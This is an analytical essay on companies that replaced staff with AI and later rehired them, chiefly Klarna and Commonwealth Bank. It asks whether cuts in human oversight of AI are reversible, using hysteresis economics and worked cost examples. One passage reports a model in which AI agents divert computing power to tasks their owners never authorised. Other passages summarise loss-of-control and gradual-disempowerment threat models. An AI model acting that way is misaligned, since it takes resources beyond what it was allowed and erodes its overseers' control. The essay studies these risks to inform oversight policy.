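# When firms replace people with AI and then bring them back: what reversals show about whether lost human oversight returns

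## The question: do cuts in human oversight come back?

Klarna, a Swedish "buy now, pay later" lender, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on an AI chatbot to cut costs. That year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia also withdrew its plan to cut 45 customer service jobs and hand the calls to an AI "voice bot", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*.

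The press calls such episodes the "AI boomerang". The Associated Press describes it as a company cutting jobs because of AI, finding that the software performs worse than expected, and then hiring people again, sometimes the ones it had laid off. A more neutral word is "reversal", meaning a documented decision to restore human workers or human review after AI had replaced them or was about to.

Most coverage treats reversals as news about jobs, but they also affect how much control people keep over AI. AI systems make mistakes, and a common safeguard is a person who can notice and correct them. If firms cut some of these people and later find they needed them, it would be good to know whether they come back.

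### What human oversight is

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability, in practice, to notice what the system does wrong and to correct or stop it. Published definitions differ in wording but share these two parts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when needed, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the rule on the European Commission's *Article 14* page will require that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar means.

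*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight (expertise, staff, monitoring tools) from the oversight an organisation achieves in practice. An organisation can have the capacity and still skip the checking to save money or time, or out of negligence. The paper is about AI research, but the distinction also applies to a bank or a phone company.

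Even a person who does check may add little. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen, who asked participants to make pretrial decisions from a case file, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make the decisions more accurate. Participants anchored on it, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions grew.

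### Four roles in one call centre

Suppose that a phone company runs a call centre, and that an AI voice bot there answers billing questions and can grant refunds.

Before the firm introduced the bot, an employee took the call about a wrong roaming charge, looked up the account and decided on the refund. She was doing the work herself, with no AI system to oversee.

Once the bot is running, some calls still reach a person, either because the bot cannot handle the query (for example, one about a dead relative's account) or because the caller insists on talking to a human. A person who takes over such cases from an AI is called a fallback.

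Review is a different job, in which a person checks an AI system's output or action before or soon after it takes effect. For example, a team leader might approve each refund above a certain sum before the money goes out, or read a sample of yesterday's transcripts and call back the customers who got a wrong answer.

In the last role, a person has the authority to stop the system. The shift manager learns that the bot has been quoting the wrong cancellation terms since this morning's software update, and she can switch it off and send every call to a person.

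Fallback and review need separate names because review can catch errors that fallback misses. Suppose the bot tells a customer that a charge is not refundable when it is, and the customer believes this and hangs up. Nothing in the call triggered a handover and the customer didn't ask for a person, so no fallback worker will hear about the error, however many the company hires. A reviewer who reads the transcript might catch it. Fallback is still a form of oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as the least demanding way for oversight to be effective. Detecting the system's errors is harder and requires someone to look for them.

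One employee can hold several of these roles, such as answering transferred calls and reading transcripts. The roles also depend on one another. A manager's power to switch off the bot is of little use if nobody is left to answer the phones. So the return of ordinary call-centre staff can strengthen oversight somewhat, even when they haven't been asked to oversee anything.

Much writing on AI uses another set of terms, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* defines. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. These terms describe a person's relation to a running system. They don't cover the person whose work the system took over, who is usually the one rehired in the boomerang stories.

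### Why firms reduce oversight

Cost is the plainest reason for firms to cut human oversight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having AI do a task falls steeply as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of having a person verify the result stays tied to human time. If a team leader needs four minutes to check a call, that doesn't change when the cost of the bot's side falls from two dollars to two cents. Checking therefore makes up a growing share of the total cost and becomes the obvious thing to cut. Catalini and colleagues note that the first AI products to spread widely were in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can verify the output in seconds. Longer and weightier tasks take more time to verify, and they expect firms to find it profitable to deploy systems whose work nobody has verified.

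Speed also puts pressure on oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than a user can meaningfully review them. People who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be under way long before any particular failure shows. Oversight then falls even though the number of reviewers stays the same and no manager decided to reduce it, so the firm has no decision to reverse.

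Firms also face pressure from rivals that make the same cuts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage against those willing to cede control to AI, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a related claim about jobs rather than oversight. In its model, automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, but all of them, owners included, end up worse off than if they had all held back. A voluntary agreement to hold back would not be self-enforcing. Because the model covers only one period, firms in it have no chance to regret the choice and rehire. It can therefore explain why firms cut jobs, but not whether they later reverse the cuts.

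Not everyone expects oversight to shrink. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that people and organisations will mostly keep control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's work. Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could help oversight. It can take over routine tasks, which gives staff more time for checking, and AI systems keep logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. If the systems also come to make fewer errors than people do, they will need less oversight. Whether a firm makes a mistake by dismissing half its reviewers therefore depends on how much checking the system still needs and how much it still gets. Chan and colleagues call the difference between the two the oversight gap.

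### Why it matters whether a cut can be undone

If a firm can undo a cut in human oversight, a mistaken cut means only a temporary loss of oversight. For example, a company might shrink the team that reviews refunds, see wrong refunds and complaints pile up, and bring the reviewers back a few months later. People would be hurt in the meantime, but the firm would learn how far it can cut, and such experiments might even be a sensible way to find out.

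The outlook is much worse if cuts in oversight are sticky, meaning that they persist, wholly or partly, after the reason for them has gone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control in which small, apparently sensible decisions, each saving some time or money, accumulate until people lack the skills to take command again and switching the systems off is no longer practical. Kulveit and colleagues also think that human influence over the economy could shrink in small steps until the loss is effectively irreversible. Both works are forecasts, and neither is based on a record of firms that tried to restore oversight and failed. The recent reversals are useful partly because they give early evidence of what happens when a firm does try.

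How much human oversight survives depends heavily on how much of each cut firms reverse, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in every round of competition firms drop a fifth of the checks that people still make. If firms restore none of them, about a third of the original checks remain after five rounds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If firms instead restore half of what they cut after each round, the net loss per round is a tenth, and 59 percent remain after five rounds. News reports of five reversals in a row would then be accurate, even though about two fifths of the checks had disappeared.

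### The simple argument

A reader of boomerang stories could easily reason as follows:

1. Because of AI, firms cut human involvement.
2. Some of these firms later restored it.
3. Therefore such cuts are not sticky.

This argument refutes the claim that no firm ever goes back, since one good case would be enough to do that. But it has four weak points as an argument about human oversight in general.

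The firms probably didn't cut oversight, since most of the people in the known cases did work that AI took over and did not supervise AI. Press accounts often miss this distinction. The Associated Press reports that hiring managers who had refilled such jobs gave the staffing firm Robert Half both "human oversight" and relationship management as reasons. But Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight does not arise incidentally, and that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, advises returning workers to offer to audit the chatbot's conversations with customers, which suggests that rehiring alone doesn't put anyone in that role.

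It is also unclear whether firms fully restored what they cut, since the return of some people is compatible with nearly any amount of lasting decline. Klarna is recruiting again but still expects to shrink from about 3,000 employees to under 2,000 by 2030, as Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports.

The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Estimating how often firms reverse AI-related cuts requires a count of all such cuts, including those never reversed. The Associated Press acknowledges that the frequency is hard to know, and Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a company that makes employment tests, told it that firms don't always publicize their reversals. If some reversals go unannounced, the published cases undercount them. But a cut that stays in place gives reporters nothing new to report, so readers hear about reversals far more readily than about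 jobs that never returned. These biases work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from anecdotes which is larger.

Finally, the forces that brought people back in these cases might not work where competition is intense or where others bear the harm. Commonwealth Bank backed down after weeks of union pressure and a dispute before the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union has an interest in claiming credit, but if it is even partly right, a workplace without a union would have faced less pressure to reverse the cuts. Elsewhere the pressure comes from the losses that the AI's mistakes cause the organisation using it, which may be called private error cost. This pressure can be strong, as it is for lawyers. Courts have sanctioned attorneys who filed citations that AI had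 made up, and *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) reports that attorneys now check AI-written briefs because failing to check costs them more than checking does.

External harm, the loss to people whom the organisation does not have to compensate, creates no such incentive to restore oversight. Catalini and colleagues see the central market failure as firms keeping the gains from unverified AI while everyone else bears the risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a related case in which firms' AI agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks that the owners never authorised. Diversion reduces each firm's income, and market prices restrain it to some degree. But it also raises the probability of a loss that hits all firms together, and each investor takes that probability as given, so ignores its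 own contribution to it. Using plausible parameter values that he asked AI models to suggest, Pinter roughly estimates that this common risk adds little to diversion for now, though adverse scenarios can imply much greater losses.

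## What it means for a decline to be sticky

People who expect cuts in human oversight to be sticky may mean that restoring it takes a long time, that it costs a lot, that firms will do it only under stronger pressure than would have prevented the cut, or that it is impossible. A firm that rehires its reviewers shows that restoring oversight is possible, but not how much pressure other firms would need to do the same.

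### Four claims and what would refute them

Take the phone company with the voice bot again, and suppose that it dissolved the team that checked the bot's refunds.

The cut may be slow to reverse. If the company decides in March that it wants the team back, it has to advertise, interview and train, and the new team might not start work until November. A natural standard for "slow" is the time the cut itself took, so the claim would be false if the company could restore a full team about as quickly as it had dismissed the old one. Slowness alone is the least worrying possibility, since the company eventually regains the oversight it had before.

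The cut may be costly to reverse. The company pays recruiters and trainers, rebuilds the software that routed refunds to the team, and perhaps offers higher wages to people it has already laid off. The reviewers' ordinary salaries don't count, because the company would have paid those anyway. The claim would be false if restoring the team cost almost nothing beyond those salaries, as it might if the company had only moved the reviewers to another department and could move them back next week. Costly reversals are often slow too, but an agency might supply trained reviewers within days for a very high fee.

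Hysteresis means that bringing oversight back requires stronger conditions than keeping it would have. Imagine two phone companies that today have the same bot, the same wages and the same kind of customers. One never dismissed its reviewers and sees no reason to, while the other dismissed them two years ago and sees no reason to rehire. Both may be acting sensibly, even though only their histories differ.

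*Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) gives the usual meaning of hysteresis as an effect that persists after its cause is removed, which is nearly the same as "sticky". The definition by conditions, in which the same conditions can produce different outcomes depending on what came before, is narrower and easier to check. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) runs the ideal check in a mathematical model by slowly raising a parameter that favours AI and then slowly lowering it. Adoption jumps at one value as the parameter rises, but drops back only at a lower value as it falls. Between the two values, the level of adoption depends on whether the parameter is rising or falling. A real firm that restored its reviewers at the same point at which it had let them go would therefore show no hysteresis.

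A slow recovery at first looks just like hysteresis, so an observer has to wait long enough to tell them apart. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) distinguishes the two in a model of people's capacity to adapt. In the model, if a period of heavy AI use pushes that capacity below a threshold, it keeps falling even after AI use returns to its original level. Recovery then requires investing directly in people's capability or temporarily changing the conditions that govern it.

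The fourth claim is that the decline is strictly irreversible, so no amount of money, time or effort that anyone could supply would restore the oversight. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a loss of control of this kind. One complete and lasting restoration refutes the claim for similar firms and tasks. Boomerang stories are most useful for testing this claim, although a firm that restores its billing reviewers doesn't prove that a hospital or an army could do the same.

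### Why the threshold for going back can be higher

Economists have mostly studied hysteresis in decisions to invest or to enter a market. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considers a firm that pays once to enter a market and once to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. He finds that the firm should enter only at a price above its running costs plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave only at a price below its running costs minus the interest on the exit cost. At prices in between, a firm that is in the market stays in and a firm that is out stays out. In his numerical solutions, this hysteresis was significant even when the one-off costs were small. The result fits the report in Dixit (1992), *Investment and Hysteresis*, that real firms stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses.

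Some of the gap exists because the firm has to recover its one-off costs. Martzoukos, of the University of Cyprus, notes that Dixit showed the gap can arise even when the future is certain. Uncertainty adds a reason to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, as summarised in *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates*, ties this to three features of a decision: the firm can't recover all its money if it changes its mind, it doesn't know the future rewards, and it has some choice about when to act. A firm deciding whether to rehire reviewers seems to fit all three. It can't get its training costs back, doesn't know how good next year's AI will be, and can put off the decision until next quarter.

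### A worked example

Suppose the phone company's reviewers cost $1.0m a year. Removing them costs a one-time $0.3m, mostly in severance pay. Restoring them costs a one-time $0.6m to recruit and train people, including retraining those who have lost some of their skill. The company looks three years ahead and doesn't discount future costs. For simplicity, assume the reviewers catch every error, so the bot's errors cost the company money only when the reviewers are gone.

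Keeping the reviewers for three years costs $3.0m. Removing them costs $0.3m plus the cost of three years of errors, so the cut saves money only if errors cost less than $0.9m a year.

Once the reviewers have left, restoring them for three years costs $3.6m, including the one-off cost. That is cheaper than doing without them only if errors without them would cost more than $1.2m a year.

The company expected errors to cost $0.5m a year, so it removed the reviewers. It later learned the true figure and again looked three years ahead.

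| True cost of errors per year | Three years without reviewers | Three years with restored reviewers | What the company does now | Would it have cut, had it known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5m | $1.5m | $3.6m | Stays without reviewers | Yes |
| $1.1m | $3.3m | $3.6m | Stays without reviewers | No |
| $1.5m | $4.5m | $3.6m | Restores them | No |

The most important case is the middle row, where errors cost the company $1.1m a year. That is more than the reviewers' salaries, but the company still saves money by tolerating the errors rather than bringing the reviewers back. It would not have cut the reviewers if it had known the true figure at the start. The company acts sensibly after its original mistake, yet the oversight doesn't return, and newspapers have no reversal to report.

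A company that expected errors to cost $0.5m restores its reviewers only if errors cost more than $1.2m, 2.4 times what it expected. The reversals we hear about should therefore come disproportionately from firms that badly underestimated the cost of errors. These reversals are compatible with hysteresis, but they could also happen without it. If removing and restoring reviewers were free, both thresholds would be $1.0m, and the company with $1.5m of errors would still restore its reviewers. We can only detect hysteresis by looking at companies that were moderately wrong. In this example, those are companies whose errors cost between $1.0m and $1.2m, which would restore their reviewers if there were no hysteresis but not if there were.

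Suppose that ten identical companies make this cut. Five find that errors cost $0.5m, as they expected, three find that errors cost $1.1m, and two find that they cost $1.5m. Five companies have therefore made a cut that they wouldn't have made with full knowledge, but only the two with $1.5m in errors bring their reviewers back. Accurate news stories about those two could leave out the other three, whose cuts are still in place.

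*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that, for a broad class of cases, the gap tends to widen as the one-off costs grow. If restoring the reviewers cost $1.2m instead of $0.6m, errors would have to cost more than $1.4m a year before the company brought them back. A short planning horizon also widens the gap. A manager who looks only one year ahead removes the reviewers if errors cost less than $0.7m and restores them only if errors cost more than $1.6m. The short horizon therefore makes the manager slightly more reluctant to remove the reviewers but much more reluctant to restore them. The effect of uncertainty is less clear. Martzoukos reports that uncertainty widened the gap in Dixit's work, whereas *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that the effect of greater volatility depends on the process that generates it.

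A company may also put off rehiring because it expects the AI to improve. Suppose that errors cost $1.5m this year, but the supplier credibly promises a better model that will cut that cost to $0.5m a year from next year. Over three years, waiting costs $2.5m, hiring reviewers for this year only and then dismissing them costs $2.9m, and keeping them for all three years costs $3.6m. The company waits, although its surprise was as large as the one that led to a reversal in the table. AI products change quickly, so firms may often have a good reason to wait for the next version, or at least be able to use it as an excuse.

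The figures in the example cover only what errors cost the company itself. If customers bear most of the harm and can't claim it back, errors might cost the company $0.3m a year and its customers $3m. The company would then remove the reviewers even if it judged its own costs correctly, and learning the combined cost would give it no financial reason to restore them.

### Where a ratchet fits

Hysteresis can occur with a single cut, while a ratchet is a process over time in which routine pressure reduces oversight and only unusual force increases it.

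The two thresholds can produce a sticky decline. For example, the cost of errors might drift between $0.85m and $1.15m a year as the bot improves and the company's price plans get more complicated, while managers assume each new figure is permanent. They remove the reviewers when the cost falls below $0.9m, but don't bring them back when it returns to $1.15m, because it is still under $1.2m. If the company has twenty review teams for twenty products, and each product's error costs fluctuate separately, it loses another team each time a new figure dips below $0.9m and restores none because no figure rises above $1.2m. After a few years most of the teams are gone, although nobody planned this and the bot makes about as many costly errors as it did at the start.

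If the cost of errors swung more widely, between $0.6m and $1.5m, the company would repeatedly dismiss and rehire its reviewers. This would be expensive and would still be hysteresis, but oversight would return each time.

The claim that oversight is in a ratchet would be false if ordinary events raised oversight about as much as they lowered it. One such event would be an annual budget round that adds reviewers because complaints have risen somewhat. The claim allows for oversight to return after exceptional events such as a scandal, a strike or a court order, so those cases would not refute it.

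### Learning about the AI, or a change in the pressure

In the worked example, the bot was bad from the beginning and the company found out. Wages didn't change, competition didn't ease, and the company was still trying to save money when it rehired the reviewers it had dismissed. Such a reversal shows that firms can correct a mistaken estimate, at least a badly mistaken one, but not what would happen if the pressure behind a cut went away.

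The pressure matters because many of the reasons to worry about oversight don't depend on firms making a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to give up oversight to keep up with their rivals, and a firm that does so may know exactly what it is losing.

The same figures can describe a cut of this sort. Suppose the phone company knows all along that errors would cost $1.1m a year. When reviewers cost $1.0m a year, it keeps them, because $1.1m is above the $0.9m threshold. Then a shortage of trained staff raises the cost of reviewers to $1.5m a year, and the company expects this to last. Keeping them for three years would now cost $4.5m and removing them $3.6m, so it removes them. Later the shortage ends and reviewers cost $1.0m again, as they did when the company employed them. But restoring them would cost $3.6m over three years and doing without them $3.3m, so it doesn't hire. The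 cut persists after the shortage that caused it has ended, even though the company never misjudged the AI.

To test directly whether oversight returns when pressure eases, we need a case in which costs or competition changed but the firm's view of the AI did not. For example, wages might fall, a rival might restore its own reviewers, or a regulator might start to fine firms for errors that used to cost them nothing. If firms restore oversight after modest changes like these, that is good evidence against hysteresis.

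Real cases will often involve both causes. Commonwealth Bank admitted an error when it withdrew its plan, but by then the union had also made the plan harder to carry through. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed, and the company's own statement may not settle it, since a firm that gave in to pressure may prefer to say that it had learned something.

### A theorem about irreversibility

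*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) derives a result under the heading "Irreversibility of Automation". The result is correct but has little to do with stickiness, although it appears to prove that firms will not go back to using people.

The model compares the "risk-adjusted cost" of giving a task to a person or to an AI system. For the person this is C + λR, where C is the cost of employing her, R is the risk she brings (errors, absence, leaving the firm) and λ is the weight the organisation gives to risk. For the AI system it is C′ + λR′, where R′ covers unreliable output, legal exposure and damage to reputation. With no further constraints, the organisation minimises this cost by giving the whole task to whichever has the lower total.

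The irreversibility result assumes that at some date the AI system is strictly cheaper than the person, risk included, and that its risk-adjusted cost never rises after that. It also assumes that the person's cost and the constraints on the organisation stay fixed, and that switching between the AI system and the person costs practically nothing. The AI system is then still cheaper at every later date, so an organisation that always picks the cheaper option never goes back to the person.

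Banerjee and Singh also prove that the best arrangement depends only on the current ranking of costs. If the AI system became more expensive than the person, the organisation would bring her back immediately. The threshold for bringing her back is therefore the same as the threshold for removing her, so the model has no hysteresis or ratchet. She stays away only because Banerjee and Singh assume that the AI's cost can move in just one direction.

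Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that "irreversibility is not absolute" and list changes that could bring the person back, including better human skills, greater AI risk and new regulation. They also list switching costs, which is odd because those costs keep the reviewers away in the reviewer example. When they discuss what firms should do, they call AI adoption "path-dependent" and present the irreversibility result as the formal version of that claim. The result can't formalize path dependence, because the past doesn't affect the best arrangement in their model.

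*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), which models the use of AI in financial markets, shows that a model of this sort may be missing the effect of AI on people's own judgement. In the class of models the paper studies, the tipping point into widespread AI use is also the tipping point out of it, unless relying on AI wears down that judgement. The paper adds that other mechanisms might produce hysteresis outside that class, and one-off costs like Dixit's are one such mechanism.

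A real reversal must break at least one of Banerjee and Singh's assumptions. The AI's cost might rise because a software update makes the bot worse or the supplier raises its price, or the constraints might change because a court or a union stops the firm. In the typical boomerang, as the Associated Press describes it, the software performs worse than expected. This breaks the first assumption, because the firm thought the AI system was cheaper when, counting its errors, it never was. Firms in the model don't make that mistake, because they know all the costs. So the reversals don't contradict the theorem, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to be rare. Banerjee and Singh call their analysis "normative rather than descriptive", meaning that it identifies the cheapest arrangement under its assumptions. They also derive testable predictions, such as sudden waves of automation once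 AI becomes the cheaper option, but those depend on the same assumptions.

Their numerical example also shows that reversals can be rare without any hysteresis. In a stylised professional services firm, an analyst costs $101,500 a year and the AI system $40,950, both adjusted for risk. The AI figure includes an estimated risk of $20,000, which the firm multiplies by 1.5. The analyst would become cheaper again only if that estimate rose to a little over $60,000, about three times its original value. Because the AI is so much cheaper, the firm would need a very large surprise to change course. A firm that had never automated would have to believe the risk was just as high to keep its analyst.

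The model describes who does a task and has no separate role for a person who oversees the AI. Banerjee and Singh count "human oversight requirements" among the costs of coordinating AI systems. So in their framework, an organisation that stops checking its AI makes the AI cheaper, unless the extra errors raise the risk term by at least as much.

### Four measures for real cases

News reports rarely include enough detail to calculate a threshold, but they can show how fast oversight came back, what restoring it cost, how much of it returned and whether it lasted.

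The speed of a reversal has two parts, best kept separate. The time from the cut to the decision to reverse it mostly reflects how quickly the firm noticed and admitted the problem. The time from that decision until people are checking the AI's work again reflects how hard the rebuilding was. A firm may take eighteen months to change its mind and two weeks to carry out the decision, for example because the people hadn't left yet. A plan withdrawn before anyone has left gives almost no information about how hard rebuilding is.

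Cost covers the one-off expense of restoring oversight: recruitment, training, new contracts, and any premium the firm has to pay to get people back. Outsiders will seldom see the total, but they may learn whether the firm rehired former employees or had to train new ones. Cost doesn't include the losses the firm suffered before it changed course. Those losses are the closest available clue to the threshold for restoring oversight, because they indicate how bad things had to get.

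Completeness is how much of what the firm cut has returned, and headcount can be a badly misleading measure of it. Suppose ten reviewers used to read 2,000 transcripts a week and could block any refund. The company dismisses them and later hires six people to answer calls that the bot transfers. By headcount, 60 percent of the loss has been restored, but still nobody reads the transcripts or can block a refund. It is better to ask what fraction of the AI's outputs people now check, whether they have enough time to check them properly, and whether they can stop the system.

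Restored oversight is durable if it survives the next occasion to cut it, such as a budget round or the launch of a better model. In the worked example, the company that restored its reviewers when errors cost $1.5m will dismiss them again as soon as it expects errors to cost less than $0.9m. That may be reasonable if the new model is that good, but the company has already been wrong once about a figure like this. And if it hired the reviewers on six-month contracts, we can't tell from a news story about their return whether anyone is still checking the refunds a year later.

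## Klarna: what was cut, what came back and what stayed automated

Many accounts of Klarna's reversal begin with layoffs, but Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the company's co-founder and chief executive, has given a different account since 2024, and Klarna's filings support most of it. Customer Experience Dive (2025), a trade publication, reported that Klarna rolled out its AI agent and laid off workers, including customer service representatives who knew the business well. Futurism described the AI as a replacement for Klarna's customer service department. If Siemiatkowski is right, Klarna had much less to bring back than these reports implied.

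### Work equal to 700 agents

Klarna published the first results from its AI assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, on 27 February 2024, about a month after it went live. In the press release, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), Klarna said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing work equal to that of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers rated the assistant about as highly as human agents, that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of eleven. OpenAI put many of the same figures on its website and Hogg (2024) reported the headline number in Fortune, but all of them come from Klarna.

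The 700 figure measures an amount of work, not a number of people. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said Klarna employed no customer service agents itself and bought the service from large outside providers. It had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. Klarna expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million, the difference between what it had planned to pay these providers and what it would now pay them.

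What happened to the agents is less clear. ITPro's *Klarna's AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* describes a post on X in which Siemiatkowski wrote that the outsourcing partners employed 200,000 people and that the agents would work for other clients. Two years later he claimed that nobody had lost a job. That is plausible for large providers with many clients, but he was describing other companies' staff, and a provider that loses the work of hundreds of agents might well let some people go. We can say with more confidence that Klarna did not sack 700 of its own employees. Part of the confusion may come from Klarna's own layoffs in 2022, which TechRadar also put at 700, though it stated in its headline that the two were unconnected. Siemiatkowski told CBS that the 2022 layoffs covered around 800 people, none of them customer service agents, and that a change in investor sentiment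 caused them.

Klarna also never removed the option of reaching a person. Siemiatkowski told CBS in 2024 that customers should still be able to speak to one. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's documents and soon passed him on to human support. By Klarna's own figures, the number of people backing up the bot fell by about a quarter.

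The assistant's savings are also hard to measure. Fintech Takes points to the filing for Klarna's stock market listing, which shows customer service and operations costs of $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The larger fall, $47 million, came in 2023, the year before the assistant launched, so the assistant can't explain it. An earlier AI tool that helped human agents work faster may explain some of it.

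### What Klarna announced in May 2025

Until the spring of 2025, Klarna's public statements all pointed towards more automation. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in February that AI could already do every human job. But in an interview Bloomberg published on 8 May, he said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that this had lowered quality. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he said it was critical to make clear to customers that they could always speak to a human if they wanted, and announced a recruitment effort to ensure they could.

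Ivanova reports that this effort had added only two agents at the time, both freelance. Klarna was testing an "Uber type of setup" in which people chose their own hours and worked from anywhere in Sweden, for pay starting at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Siemiatkowski thought some of them might be Klarna customers.

PYMNTS reports that Klarna hoped the pilot's recruits would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced human agents it still used. So the recruits were meant to take over work from other people, not from the chatbot. A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that, apart from these freelancers, the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, and that it was "very much still AI-first".

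About a week later, Siemiatkowski himself also said that the headlines about a retreat were wrong, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Klarna CEO*. He said the assistant was still handling two thirds of customer service chats and had taken on the work of another 100 agents since the previous year. It could now tell people why Klarna had refused them certain services, which it couldn't do at launch. Klarna was hiring people for more demanding conversations that it had previously outsourced. He admitted he had been too optimistic about timing, and compared himself to Elon Musk in promising within three months what would probably take three years. PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO* reports that he also credited AI that same week with helping to cut Klarna's staff by 40 percent.

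### What happened afterwards

By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, 22 percent more than at launch, and Siemiatkowski put the savings at $60 million.

Klarna's estimates of how many human agents its chatbot equals are hard to compare over time. At launch, Klarna equated 2.3 million conversations a month with the work of 700 agents, or about 3,300 each. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with the work of about 800 people, or roughly 1,600 each. An errand may take several conversations, or the bot may have been handling harder cases that would take a person longer. Either way, the estimated number of agents can rise while the number of contacts stays flat or falls.

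Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose to $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, from $42 million a year earlier, according to Customer Experience Dive. Some of the increase may have gone back into human support, but the category also includes operations, which may have nothing to do with answering customers. Costs grew by 19 percent over the year while active users grew by 32 percent, so Klarna was spending less per user than before.

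In its newest results, Klarna (2026) reports spending of $54 million for the third quarter of 2026 and restates the year-earlier figure as $53 million, perhaps because it has reclassified some costs. Spending therefore rose about 2 percent, while revenue rose 12 percent and active users 7 percent. The press release gives no figure for the assistant's work or the number of human agents, but a large return of people would be hard to fund with such a small increase in spending.

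Siemiatkowski has described human help as something of a luxury. In June 2025 he told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*, that reaching a real person would become "a VIP thing" for which customers might pay extra. In February 2026, on the podcast 20VC, he compared AI service to factory furniture, which everyone gets because it is cheap, and human service to the work of an artisan. Customer Experience Dive reported that on the podcast he still wanted to offer a human connection to everyone who asks for it. Human help can be both a luxury and available to everyone who asks only while asking is free. If Klarna ever charged for a human agent, the customers with the least money would be the first to lose access to one, and at a lender these customers often have the most complicated problems.

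By then the company was recruiting agents from among its most enthusiastic customers. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Siemiatkowski's claim that satisfaction scores for these agents were "through the roof". Neither Siemiatkowski nor Klarna seems to have said how many there are, so the only published number is still two. Siemiatkowski also said he wanted to rely less on outsourced service in the long run, which makes the total even harder to guess.

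### Employees, consultants and outsourced agents

Press reports give several figures for the size of Klarna's workforce, which are easier to reconcile without the outsourced agents, since the employee counts exclude them. The first three year-end figures below come from the listing filing, as reported by Banking Dive (2025). The last one and the totals that include consultants come from Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*.

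| End of year | Employees | Employees and consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,527 | not given |
| 2023 | 4,352 | not given |
| 2024 | 3,422 | 3,841 |
| 2025 | 2,795 | 3,149 |

Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence helps Klarna double revenues with half the staff* (2025) reports that the workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 in three years, which agrees with this series. Munis (2026), in *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*, gives a higher starting figure of more than 7,000 employees in 2022. Both starting figures can be right. Klarna laid off about 800 people during 2022, and others may have left without being replaced, so the workforce could have numbered over 7,000 early in the year and 5,527 by December. The larger figure may also include consultants.

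How much of the decline one attributes to AI depends on the starting date. Customer Experience Dive attributes the whole fall from 7,000 to 3,000 employees to AI, but by Klarna's year-end figures, about 1,500 of those people had gone by the end of 2022, before Klarna announced its partnership with OpenAI in 2023. Even after that, AI was not the only cause, since Siemiatkowski told Edgecliffe-Johnson that the cuts were meant to reduce losses that he blamed partly on his own overhiring.

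Most of the later decline came from not replacing people who left. Fortune (2025) reports that Klarna stopped hiring late in 2023 and lost about a fifth of its staff each year through normal departures. Klarna must still have hired at least a hundred people in 2025, because 740 employees left that year but the headcount fell by only 627.

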